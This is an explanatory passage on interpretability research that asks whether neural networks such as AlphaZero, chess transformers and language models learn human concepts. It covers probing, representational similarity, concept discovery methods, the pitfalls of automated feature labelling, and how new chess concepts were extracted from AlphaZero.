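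McGrath and colleagues drew positions from 100,000 recorded human games and ran them through AlphaZero's network, which has 20 blocks of layers. They trained a probe for each concept at each block, typically on 100,000 positions, and tested it on 30,000 others. They repeated this for versions of the network saved at different points over a million training steps. As controls, they tried to predict the concepts from the raw input and from an untrained network.

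For many concepts, the controls scored poorly, and so did AlphaZero until about step 32,000, when its scores began to rise quickly. Most of the increase came in the first ten blocks, after which the scores levelled off. In a separate analysis, McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the number of pieces of each type on each side. The best-fitting weights approached the values in beginners' textbooks, where a queen is worth far more than a pawn. This is evidence that AlphaZero's evaluation follows material, and not only that a probe can find material in its activations.

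A network that had never seen a human game learned many of the concepts humans use to describe chess. This is evidence against the view that an AI's concepts are entirely alien. It also fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, although chess is a narrow domain with fixed rules, and a player can hardly win at it without a concept of material.

AlphaZero's overlap with human concepts was incomplete, and some of it shrank during training. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations as AlphaZero improved, then harder as it improved further. Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. Imbalance, a Stockfish score for unequal combinations of pieces, could be predicted from early layers but not from the last one, and it had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluation.

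The score for threats follows the shape of Olah's curve, rising and then falling as the program gets stronger. But this is only one concept in one program, and the probes could not show what replaced it. McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations into components without labels, but most components from later layers remained unexplained. They think the human concepts on their list mostly describe the earlier layers, and that understanding the later ones will require new methods.

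### A chess transformer and shuffled pieces

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a clearer decline from early to late layers. They studied an 18-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million adjustable numbers. It plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares deep in enemy territory where a knight is hard to dislodge). Their examples were drawn from 1,500 positions that experts had chosen and labelled.

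In the early layers, the best method identified the concepts with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had typically dropped to between 50% and 65%, where guessing would give about 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent chess as people do, while the deeper ones, which determine the move, drift towards "alien representations".

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. Memorised openings are useless there, but the strategic concepts still apply. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. With the best method, the scores of probes trained on ordinary chess fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. They give the overall drop as 10–20%, but the drops in their results range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points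 across all concepts and methods. They infer that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract understanding.

This may be partly true, but the network plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level. A probe reads what the network computes, so when the network misjudges unfamiliar positions, the probe's input is worse too. The drop shows that the network's version of a knight outpost works less well in unusual positions than a strong player's would. It doesn't show whether that version is a list of memorised patterns or a more general concept that the network fails to apply when the back row is arranged unusually.

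Results from Lomasov and colleagues' third method cast some doubt on the size of all these numbers. This method uses a small neural network that reads the activations at every position in the input, whereas the simpler probes read them at only one. With suitable settings, it could reproduce the logistic regression probe's predictions, so it should be able to do at least as well. But it scored much lower, for example 66.8% against 81.8% for pawn play in the centre. The information must have been present, since the logistic regression probe found it in the same layer. Training presumably failed to find the right settings, perhaps because there were too few examples. An accuracy of 60% in a late layer may therefore be partly due to the probe.

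### What a falling probe score can mean

Even with a perfect probe and unlimited data, a human concept could become harder to read for several reasons.

The network's last layers may no longer contain the information. A chess network, for example, may use control of the centre to judge a move and then discard it, because the last layers only have to output the judgement. The concept would then have shaped the move even though it is absent from those layers. McGrath and colleagues similarly suggest that AlphaZero's later blocks may be used to select a move.

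Another possibility is that the information is still there in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Suppose a layer represents "the centre is contested" as either +1 or −1 along some direction, equally often, and its absence as 0. A linear probe has to place a single threshold on this scale. If half the positions have a contested centre, the probe will get at most 75% of all positions right, wherever it puts the threshold. A rule that ignored the sign would get every position right. McGrath and colleagues allow for this by describing their scores as measuring information accessible to an observer limited to linear models.

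Finally, the network may have replaced the human concept with a different one that agrees with it only in some positions. McGrath and colleagues found a likely case when they examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors. In 12 of these positions, the probe's reading of AlphaZero favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could capture the black queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search continues until an exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through one, so its network has to anticipate the recapture. If this explanation is right, a chess player can easily understand how the two evaluations differ, but a researcher who looked only at the probe's average score would have missed the difference.

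Only the last of these explanations involves a concept that people might lack. To tell them apart, a researcher can try a more flexible probe on the same layer, which should recover a concept stored in a nonlinear form. However, a sufficiently flexible probe could compute the concept from other information about the board. The researcher can also examine the errors, as McGrath and colleagues did. If the network has replaced a concept with a different one, the errors should have something in common. Lomasov and colleagues show that accuracy falls in deeper layers, but this isn't enough evidence to call those layers alien, because the network could have used and discarded the concepts or stored them differently.

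### Agreement between networks

If the world favours certain concepts, networks should converge with each other as well as with people. McGrath and colleagues compared four AlphaZero training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and found that they didn't fully converge. In a famous position of the Ruy Lopez opening, two runs assigned about 90% probability to one reply for Black, while the other two assigned it less than 8% and strongly preferred a different reply. Human experts consider the two replies equally good, so the disagreement didn't make any of the runs weaker. When several approaches work equally well, chance may decide which one a network learns.

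For larger and more varied networks, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis* in 2024, under which increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even if they learn from different kinds of data. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) reports that Huh and colleagues found more similarity among the more capable vision models, and that similarity also increased between vision models and language models trained separately.

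Researchers can't match two networks' activations neuron by neuron, because networks differ in size and arrangement. Instead, they often give both networks the same sentences and measure how far apart the activations for each pair of sentences are within each network. If the pairs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other, the two networks have a similar structure.

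Part of the reported convergence came from the way it was measured. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes a correction that uses random shuffling to estimate how high a score would be with no real correspondence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applied this kind of correction and found that differences in the networks' width and depth largely explained the reported convergence of their overall structure. Agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained after the correction.

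Wu and Khosla compared the distances between sentences in 16 language models. Across all pairs of sentences, the average correlation between models was about 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When they compared only each sentence's nearest neighbours, about half a percent of the set, the correlation dropped to about 0.10. Two models might both place soup recipes close together and far from court rulings, but one might place tomato soup closer to gazpacho and the other closer to minestrone.

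This is compatible with the finding that local agreement is what survives. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* examines whether agreement grows as models become more capable, while Wu and Khosla measured how high it is for a given pair of models. Agreement among near neighbours can be low and still be rising. The first analysis also counts shared neighbours, whereas the second ranks the distances between them. Neighbours are all at similar distances, so a slight difference between two models can change the ranking a good deal, which may explain some of the drop from 0.53 to 0.10.

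Wu and Khosla also kept the kind of sentence fixed instead of the distance. Agreement was 0.50 among paraphrases of the same sentence, about the same as the 0.48 among a varied set of sentences, but it was 0.33 among sentences that shared only their grammatical form. How much two models seem to share concepts therefore depends a lot on which sentences a researcher chooses.

The weak agreement doesn't seem to arise only because researchers look for straight directions. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) instead compares curved structures in the activations. It found strong agreement between larger and smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen family, but weak agreement between models from different families.

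None of these studies compares networks with people, so they bear on human concepts only indirectly. Language models learn from largely overlapping collections of human text, and they could all pick up the same regularity that no person has noticed. High agreement would then reflect a shared concept without a human counterpart. Disagreement is a little more informative. If two models arrange the same sentences differently, they can't both match the fine distinctions a given person would draw, though two people may also draw them differently.

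### Language models and human judgements

More direct comparisons test models against human judgements. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) reports on models that process both images and text, in three sizes from 4 to 30 billion parameters. Before any special training, the larger models came closer to human judgements of similarity. Training on human judgements then brought all three sizes to about the same accuracy, between 56% and 57%. The paper attributes this ceiling to the training, which used only the most important factor behind each judgement and about 2% of the available data. The remaining gap between models and people is therefore weak evidence that the models lack human concepts.

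In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) looked at where models and people differ. Twenty native speakers of Mandarin and five language models rated 766 nouns and verbs, taken from a set of stories, on ten dimensions, including time, space, causality, emotion and animacy (how closely the word relates to living things). The larger models' ratings were more like the human ones.

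Hong and colleagues also recorded the brain activity of one person telling the stories and 22 people listening to them. They tested how well the ratings explained the way the listeners' brain activity followed the speaker's. Human and machine ratings both helped explain it, and larger models again came closer to the human results. Human and machine results differed most in animacy, emotion and socialness. Human raters can draw on their own experience of these dimensions, so the pattern roughly fits Yudkowsky's comment about reflective concepts. It also fits the possibility that text describes feelings less completely than it describes time and space, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

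The five models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and none is current, so newer models may have narrowed the gaps. The ratings also show only how a model answers questions about human concepts, which may differ from the concepts it uses to produce other text. Hong and colleagues chose the ten dimensions in advance, and all are human ones. A model that also sorted words along an eleventh dimension that people don't have could still match the human ratings perfectly on the other ten.

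## Discovering concepts without labels, and then labelling them

To notice a dimension that people don't have, researchers need to look for structure first and name it afterwards. Several methods do this without a list of concepts, but each assumes that concepts take a particular form inside a network and will miss or distort those that take a different form.

### Groups of similar image segments

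*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method for image classifiers. To find out which concepts a network uses to recognise police vans, ACE cuts 50 photographs of them into segments of neighbouring, similar pixels, at three levels of detail to capture whole objects, their parts and their textures. It resizes every segment to fill an image, runs it through the network and records the activations in a late layer. It then sorts the segments into 25 clusters by the similarity of their activations, keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster, and discards clusters that are small or come from only a few photographs. Finally, it estimates how much each remaining cluster matters to the network's decision.

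Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of the classifier Inception-V3. For police vans, the lettering on the side was important and the asphalt underneath was not. For basketball, the players' jerseys were the most important concept, ahead of the ball. The researchers checked 50 training photographs of basketball and found jerseys in 48. Someone who started with a list of labels might never have thought to test for jerseys.

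People found the clusters easy to recognise. Thirty participants tried to pick the odd one out of sets of six images. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. They agreed less about what to call the clusters. When they described each cluster in one word, an average of 56% chose the most popular word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". So people can sort new examples by the same concept and still label it differently.

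ACE treats a concept as a visible patch that recurs across photographs of one class. This excludes anything that depends on how patches are arranged, such as whether a wheel is under a car or beside it. To test how much arrangement matters, Ghorbani and colleagues pasted the four most important concepts of each class onto a blank image in random positions. For 20 classes, the network recognised more than 80% of these images. For somewhat less than half of the classes, it recognised 40% or fewer. The loss of arrangement may partly explain these low rates, but the network had also not been trained on such collages.

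ACE also discards small clusters, which excludes rare concepts. It aims for concepts that people find meaningful, so the 99% partly reflects the filtering. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that the few incoherent clusters that remained may be errors, or may arise because "things that are similar to the neural network are not similar to humans". If the second explanation is right, these clusters are the place to look for a concept without a human counterpart. None of them was among the five most important for any of the 100 classes, which is mild evidence that this classifier did not rely on them much.

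### Sums of parts

ACE has to put each segment into a single cluster, even if the segment shows both a chainsaw and the jeans of the person holding it. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) instead allows part of an image to contain several concepts in different amounts. It takes the images that a network assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, and cuts random rectangular crops from them. It then uses non-negative matrix factorisation to find a small set of directions that can be added together, in amounts that are never negative, to approximate the activations of every crop. One crop might be 3 parts "engine" and 2 parts "jeans", while another might be 4 parts "tree trunk" and nothing else.

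If a concept looks like a jumble, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and repeats the process at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged its components. Because a concept that makes sense to people may not be one the network relies on, Fel and colleagues also randomly weaken the concepts and measure how much of the variation in the output each one is responsible for.

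Another experiment tested whether CRAFT's concepts helped people predict the network's decisions on new images. For huskies and wolves, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations were right 95.5% of the time in the last of three sessions, compared with 62.9% for people without explanations. For red foxes and kit foxes, CRAFT's explanations made people slightly worse, and none of the other methods tested helped either. The network may have distinguished the foxes by something that the methods didn't extract or that people couldn't use, but it isn't clear from the results which.

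CRAFT has limitations too. It can't represent a concept as one thing minus another, such as "a wheel without its tyre" as wheel minus tyre, because the amounts are never negative. For the most common type of image network, it averages the activations over each crop, which discards most of the information about location. It also usually works on one class at a time, so it may miss a concept that contributes a little to hundreds of classes.

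### Directions in a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary, can be used on data other than images and across many classes. They treat a concept as a direction that is active only occasionally. The penalty on using many entries discourages entries that are nearly always active, so the method is poorly suited to finding a concept that plays some part in almost every sentence.

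Concepts that vary along a curve are another poor fit. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a position on a circle, with 11 p.m. next to midnight. The circle needs at least two directions. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), an SAE captures such a shape through a group of entries that together span the space it lies in. A labeller who looks at one entry at a time might label one "morning" and another "late evening". Both labels could be accurate, but they wouldn't show that the network represents time as a circle.

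A different type of SAE has a different blind spot. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that the design of an SAE's encoder, the part that determines which entries switch on, limits which sets of inputs an entry can respond to. Entries will correspond to single concepts only if the network organises its concepts in a way that suits that design. What an SAE finds therefore depends on its own design as well as on the network.

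### Writing a label and testing it

The results of all three methods still need labels. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys how researchers label the parts of language models. Usually, another language model writes a description based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly. Researchers then test the description by asking a judge model to predict, from the description alone, how the feature will respond to new passages.

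Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 of 100,000 passages and the labeller calls it "legal text". The label fits 2,000 of the passages, and the feature fires on 600 of them. The label's precision, the share of legal passages on which the feature fires, is 600/2,000, or 30%. Its recall, the share of the feature's passages that are legal, is 600/1,000, or 60%.

A single overall score can make this label look much better. A judge who relied on the label would be wrong about 1,400 legal passages where the feature doesn't fire and 400 passages where it does. The judge would still be right about 98.2% of all passages, but a label that fitted no passages would score 99%. A fairer test uses equal numbers of passages with and without the feature. The judge would then be right about 60% of the passages where the feature fires and 98.6% of those where it doesn't, for an average of 79%. So a label can score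 almost 80% on a balanced test even though 70% of the passages it describes don't activate the feature.

Scores of this size are common in current work. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the measure in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, as the share of passages for which the judge correctly predicts whether the feature will fire. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports automated labelling scores of about 0.8 for SAEs trained in several different ways. Whether 0.8 is a good score depends on the mix of passages in the test, as the "legal text" example shows.

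The scores also depend on decisions that have little to do with the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in labelling scores to choices in the procedure, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies shortcuts in the structure of the test data that make it possible to score descriptions without reading them. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one language model wrote the descriptions and another judged them, and the two then swapped roles, which guards against a result that depends on one judge. But the test compared passages that activate a feature with random passages that don't, which are easy to tell apart. Overly broad descriptions do well on such a test because random passages seldom include near misses, and according to Feldhus and Kopf, language models tend to write such descriptions.

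The share of features that lack an adequate label is harder to estimate, partly because researchers have no agreed standard for "adequate". The largest count that Feldhus and Kopf report is from 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored each description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and only about 1,000 descriptions (0.3%) scored at least 0.8. This figure is old and covers neurons rather than SAE features.

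*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a more recent count, for an SAE trained on Boltz-1, a network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other molecules. It tested 141 features without writing any labels. The judge saw four examples that activated the feature and one that didn't, and had to find the odd one out. It did significantly better than chance for 61 features, though about seven would pass by luck. The other 80, or 57%, did not pass. The features came from a middle band of frequencies, so this share can't be applied to the whole dictionary. The test also only determines whether the examples look alike to the judge, so a feature could fail because it is noise or because it responds to something about proteins that the judge doesn't recognise.

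### What the strongest examples hide

Labels for real networks can also fit only a feature's strongest examples, as the invented "cooking" label did. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model from Google. In a collection of questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear and convincing label.

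Bolukbasi and colleagues then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sets had been selected. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the sets drawn at random. They also found patterns in 82% of the sets that most strongly activated a random direction, which the researchers had generated without reference to anything the network had learned. The patterns alone therefore don't show that the neurons had meanings.

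This is partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so they lie close together in activation space. The sentences furthest in any direction are often neighbours, and neighbours tend to share a topic. Each of the four collections occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences have different topics in each collection. Some annotators also saw patterns more readily than others. One recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, and another recorded 23 in 40 sets.

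Some of BERT's directions still had a stable connection to certain words, though the ten sentences that activated them most strongly were a poor guide to it. Bolukbasi and colleagues also examined the whole range of a neuron's activations and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared at different levels. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation for about a quarter of word-neuron pairs. This held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is far more than chance would produce.

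If random directions attract convincing labels, a label is weak evidence that researchers have found a concept. A concept without a name would also be harder to notice, because the labeller would rarely fail to produce a label.

### What a low score can mean

Suppose a more careful test reveals that "legal text" has a precision of only 30%. There are several possible reasons.

If the 400 passages that the label misses are all about chess, the SAE may have merged two ordinary concepts into one feature, and sorting the passages into groups would reveal this. Alternatively, the label may be bad. Perhaps the feature responds to exceptions, such as "unless the tenant agrees", which are common in contracts but also appear in the rules of board games. A better label would then raise both precision and recall.

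The feature may also correspond to an unnamed concept. Automated scoring can't detect this, because the judge receives only the description, and no short phrase would capture the concept. An intruder test like the one for Boltz-1 has an advantage here, since it uses examples instead of a description.

Finally, the feature may be noise, a by-product of the method with no role in the network's computation. If so, changing its activation should have no systematic effect on the output. Failing to find a description doesn't show that the feature is noise, because people may not have tried the right one.

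### Addition and multiplication on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out in detail how a small transformer does addition modulo 113. This kind of addition works like a clock with 113 hours, so 50 + 80 gives 17, because 130 is 17 past the full circle. The network trained on 30% of all pairs of numbers. It memorised these first and, much later in training, began to answer the other pairs correctly.

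Nobody teaches children to add the way this network does. It converts each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and then compares the result with the angle of every possible answer. For inputs *a* and *b* and a possible answer *c*, it calculates roughly

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for five values of *k*, called frequencies, and adds up the results. The cosine has its highest value, 1, when *c* is the correct answer. One frequency would not be enough. With *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high gets 0.998, which is almost indistinguishable from the correct one. With the other four frequencies, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the same wrong answer gets −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five count equally, it ends up with a total of about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

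A labeller who knows only ordinary arithmetic might study the direction in the network that carries the cosine of the sum for *k* = 14. If the feature counts as firing when this cosine is above 0.95, it fires for the sums 0, 8, 16, 24, 32, 40, 73, 81, 89, 97 and 105. The labeller might call it "multiples of eight". Six of the 15 multiples of eight from 0 to 112 are on the list, so the label has a precision of 40% and a recall of 55%. The numbers from 73 upwards would look like errors or a second, unrelated concept. But the wave repeats every 113/14, or about 8.07, so its peaks drift away from the multiples of eight. The low scores come entirely from the description, because the feature itself is perfectly regular.

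Nanda and colleagues found the right description by using Fourier analysis, which breaks the activations down into waves. For 433 of the network's 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity. When the researchers replaced these neurons' activity with the formula's values, the network's error rose by only 3% and its accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network do much worse, while removing everything except those frequencies reduced its error by 70%. These interventions are much stronger evidence than the formula's close fit, because they show that the network depends on the waves.

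Researchers misjudged similar networks, trained on modular multiplication, because they lacked the right description. Two groups had reported that these networks used all frequencies, with no clear pattern, which suggested a method that was harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that the groups had arranged the numbers in the wrong order. Instead of 1, 2, 3, 4, one can list the numbers by repeatedly multiplying by 3 modulo 113, which gives 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17, 51 and so on until every number from 1 to 112 has appeared. In this order, multiplication becomes addition. The number 9 is two steps from the start and 27 is three, so their product is five steps from the start, at 17. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 9 × 27 is 243, which is 17 modulo 113.

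With the numbers in their usual order, none of the network's 512 neurons had most of its activity at a single frequency. In the new order, 496 did, and the network's representation of its input numbers was concentrated in four frequencies. Nguyen took the new order from the mathematics of the task rather than fitting it to the activations, so the improvement is unlikely to be an accident. The evidence is weaker than for addition because Nguyen reports patterns but no interventions like those of Nanda and colleagues. In further runs with different random starting points, about 80% of the networks used the same mechanism, and the rest may work some other way. Networks that add also vary. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms.

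Both networks use recombined concepts. Waves, angles and repeated multiplication are in mathematics textbooks, but people don't use them to add or multiply whole numbers. Once someone suggested the right description, others could understand and check it. It helped that the researchers knew the exact rule each network had learned, and for multiplication this was enough to work out which order to try. For most features of a language model, nobody knows the rule in advance, so a feature that looks like noise may need a description that researchers have no obvious way to guess.

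## How new chess concepts were extracted from AlphaZero

In chess, researchers can test a concept before anyone has described it, by checking whether it helps a player find better moves. Schut and colleagues used this test to look for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack. They calculated unlabeled vectors (directions in the space of activations) and kept only those that helped a weaker network choose AlphaZero's moves and that seemed to be missing from human games.

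In one example from the preprint by Schut and colleagues, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5), and a grandmaster who worked on the position also chose this move. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to White's back row (Qc1), then regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to organise a defence. Schut and colleagues nevertheless call it the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept behind it, roughly, as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board".

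### Turning a choice of moves into a vector

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the result. The search uses these numbers to decide which continuations to explore, and builds a tree of moves and replies. The preferred line in this tree is the one in which each side always plays the move with the best estimate for that side. Other lines are inferior because their estimates are worse or the search visited them less often. In the example, the preferred line begins with Qc1, and an inferior one might begin with Rxh5.

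Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero prefers one line over another because of a concept. They define a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions that optimises one or more concepts. For example, a plan may increase the activity of White's pieces or avoid the loss of a piece. The researchers ignore pairs of lines with similar estimates and visit counts, because AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary.

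They then run the positions from both lines through the network and record the activations in one layer. If the plan increases a concept, the vector for that concept should give a higher reading along the preferred line than along the inferior one, at every step:

**v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ for every step t

Here **v** is the vector, **z**ₜ⁺ and **z**ₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the inferior line, and the dot stands for the weighted sum that gives the reading. For a plan that avoids something, the researchers reverse the inequality. If a concept matters only to the side carrying out the plan, they compare every second step.

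Many vectors can meet these conditions, so Schut and colleagues choose the one whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values. This usually sets most weights to zero, which fits their view that a concept contains nothing irrelevant.

For example, suppose a layer has three neurons. After one move, the activations in the preferred line minus those in the inferior line are (2, 1, 0). After two moves, the difference is (1, −0.5, 0.5). Suppose also that the preferred line's reading must be at least 1 higher than the inferior line's both times. The vector (0, 1, 3) gives a difference of exactly 1 both times, but its weights add up to 4. The vector (0.9, 0, 0.2) gives differences of 1.8 and 1, and its weights add up to 1.1. The best solution is (1, 0, 0), which gives differences of 2 and 1 with a total weight of 1. No smaller total could work, because each unit of weight adds at most 1 to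 the second difference.

The method needs the margin of 1. The published inequalities require only that the preferred line's reading be at least as high as the other's. The vector (0, 0, 0) satisfies them because all its readings are zero, and no vector has a smaller total, so the method as written would always return it. Schut and colleagues state no margin in the preprint or its appendix. They did obtain usable vectors, so their program must have excluded zero somehow, probably with a margin like the one in the example. The size of the margin would hardly matter, because doubling it doubles every weight and leaves the direction unchanged.

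### How much a vector proves

To reduce the number of possible solutions, Schut and colleagues add more inferior lines that branch off later in the preferred line, generally stopping five moves before its end. A preferred line of ten moves, counting both sides' moves, produces fewer than 50 comparisons. Layer 19, one of the layers they searched, has 16,384 neurons, so the vector has 16,384 weights to adjust. With so many more weights than comparisons, a solution will almost always exist, even if a coin toss at each step decided which line must have the higher reading. Finding a vector that fits one position is therefore almost no evidence that the vector represents a concept.

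The preference for few neurons is also hard to reconcile with superposition, in which a network spreads its features across many neurons. Suppose the network's variable in the three-neuron example is the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). It rises at both steps, by 2 and by 0.2. To reach the margin at the second step, we would have to multiply it by 5, which gives (3, 4, 0), whose entries total 7. The method would still return (1, 0, 0), which separates the two lines with a total of only 1 but isn't the variable the network uses.

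A vector could also meet the conditions just by tracking how well White is doing. AlphaZero prefers a line because its search predicts a better result, so such a vector would tend to read higher along White's preferred lines. It would not represent a new concept, and the later filters would probably reject it, since White does well in plenty of human games too. Still, the inequalities establish only that a vector's reading correlates with AlphaZero's choice. To show that a concept leads AlphaZero to choose Qc1, we would need to weaken the concept inside the network and see whether the preference for Qc1 disappears.

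Schut and colleagues first tested the method on labelled concepts and report that it found good vectors from few examples, which is some evidence that it can recover real concepts. The labelled concepts included the presence of certain pieces, Stockfish's concepts and various openings, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess. In those tests, the researchers knew which positions contained the concept. They lacked this knowledge for the unlabelled vectors, so they used filtering to get other evidence.

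### Teaching another network

Schut and colleagues first filtered the positions. They took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% of the points in a match. They then selected positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions disagreed about the best move. A concept that explains such a disagreement probably emerged late in training, so it is less likely to be elementary. They worked with 3,974 positions from 1,308 games.

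The second filter tests whether a concept can be taught. For each vector, the researchers looked for other positions, called prototypes, in which the vector's reading was at least as high along the preferred line as along an inferior one at every step. They randomly split the prototypes into a training set and a test set. As the student, they wanted an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but seemed not to have learned the concept, so they took the latest version that chose the same best move as the final AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

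The student trained on the first set until its move probabilities came closer to AlphaZero's. The researchers then measured how often it chose AlphaZero's move in the test positions, which it hadn't seen. They repeated this with a student that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because training on any moves from a much stronger player might help. The student that trained on prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps.

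This is much better evidence than the inequalities, because the student had to apply what it had learned to new positions. It is less clear that the student learned one specific concept. The student trained on prototypes also did better on *random* positions than the student trained on random positions, so prototypes seem to be better training examples in general, perhaps because each contains a clear difference between a good line and a poor one. Schut and colleagues write that a random vector would bring no improvement. Prototypes chosen with a random vector, or with another concept's vector, would be a stricter comparison than random positions, because they would also be training examples of this kind.

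Schut and colleagues report that 97.6% of the candidates dropped out at this stage. They link this figure to the 20% agreement rule for choosing the student, not to the comparison with random training, but they don't explain how that rule eliminates a concept. Possibly, for most candidates, every potential student already agreed with AlphaZero too often. If so, most of the rejected vectors failed because they represented something AlphaZero had learned early, and we can infer little from the figure about how many would have been hard to teach.

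### Counting directions

The student test doesn't measure whether people already know a concept. Before searching for concepts, Schut and colleagues looked for signs that AlphaZero's games contain something human games don't. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from human games through AlphaZero's network and calculated the *rank* of the activations in several layers. The rank is the number of independent directions the activations span, meaning directions that can't be produced by combining the others.

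| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have a rank about 5% higher than human games in layer 19 and 3% higher in layer 23, which feeds into the choice of move. Schut and colleagues treat rank informally as a proxy for the number of concepts, and chose to search these two layers.

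Rank is a poor proxy. The figures for layer 19 imply that AlphaZero's games span at least 412 independent directions that the human games don't. But the human games may also span directions that AlphaZero's don't, and we can't tell how many from rank. Because of superposition, directions also don't correspond one-to-one with concepts, and some of the extra directions may be mixtures that mean nothing by themselves.

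The extra directions might also arise only because AlphaZero's games contain different positions. Schut and colleagues reject this explanation because the input has a slightly lower rank for AlphaZero's games than for human games. But the input's rank depends little on how the pieces are combined. Suppose the input has only two entries, one for a white queen on c1 and one for a black king on f8. One set of positions contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a second set also contains (1, 1), where both pieces are present. Both sets have rank 2. If we add a neuron that fires only when both pieces are present, the first set becomes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which still has rank 2, but the second also contains (1, 1, 1) and has rank 3. The extra direction comes from an extra combination of pieces and doesn't depend on what the players knew.

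The sample could also affect the rank. Schut and colleagues used more positions than there are neurons in any layer so that sample size would not limit the rank. But a neuron that responds only to a rare type of endgame adds nothing to the rank if the sample contains no such endgame. A larger collection of human games might therefore close some of the gap.

### Scoring novelty

The third filter looks at each concept separately. Schut and colleagues used a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, to list the directions that account for most of the activations in AlphaZero's games, in order of importance. They did the same for human games. They then tried to rebuild the concept's vector from the first few directions on each list. The novelty score is the error with the human list minus the error with AlphaZero's list, so a positive score means that AlphaZero's games account for the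 concept better. (The published formula uses directions with one entry per position, which can't be combined into a vector with one entry per neuron. The same calculation also yields directions of the right length, and those are presumably what the researchers used.)

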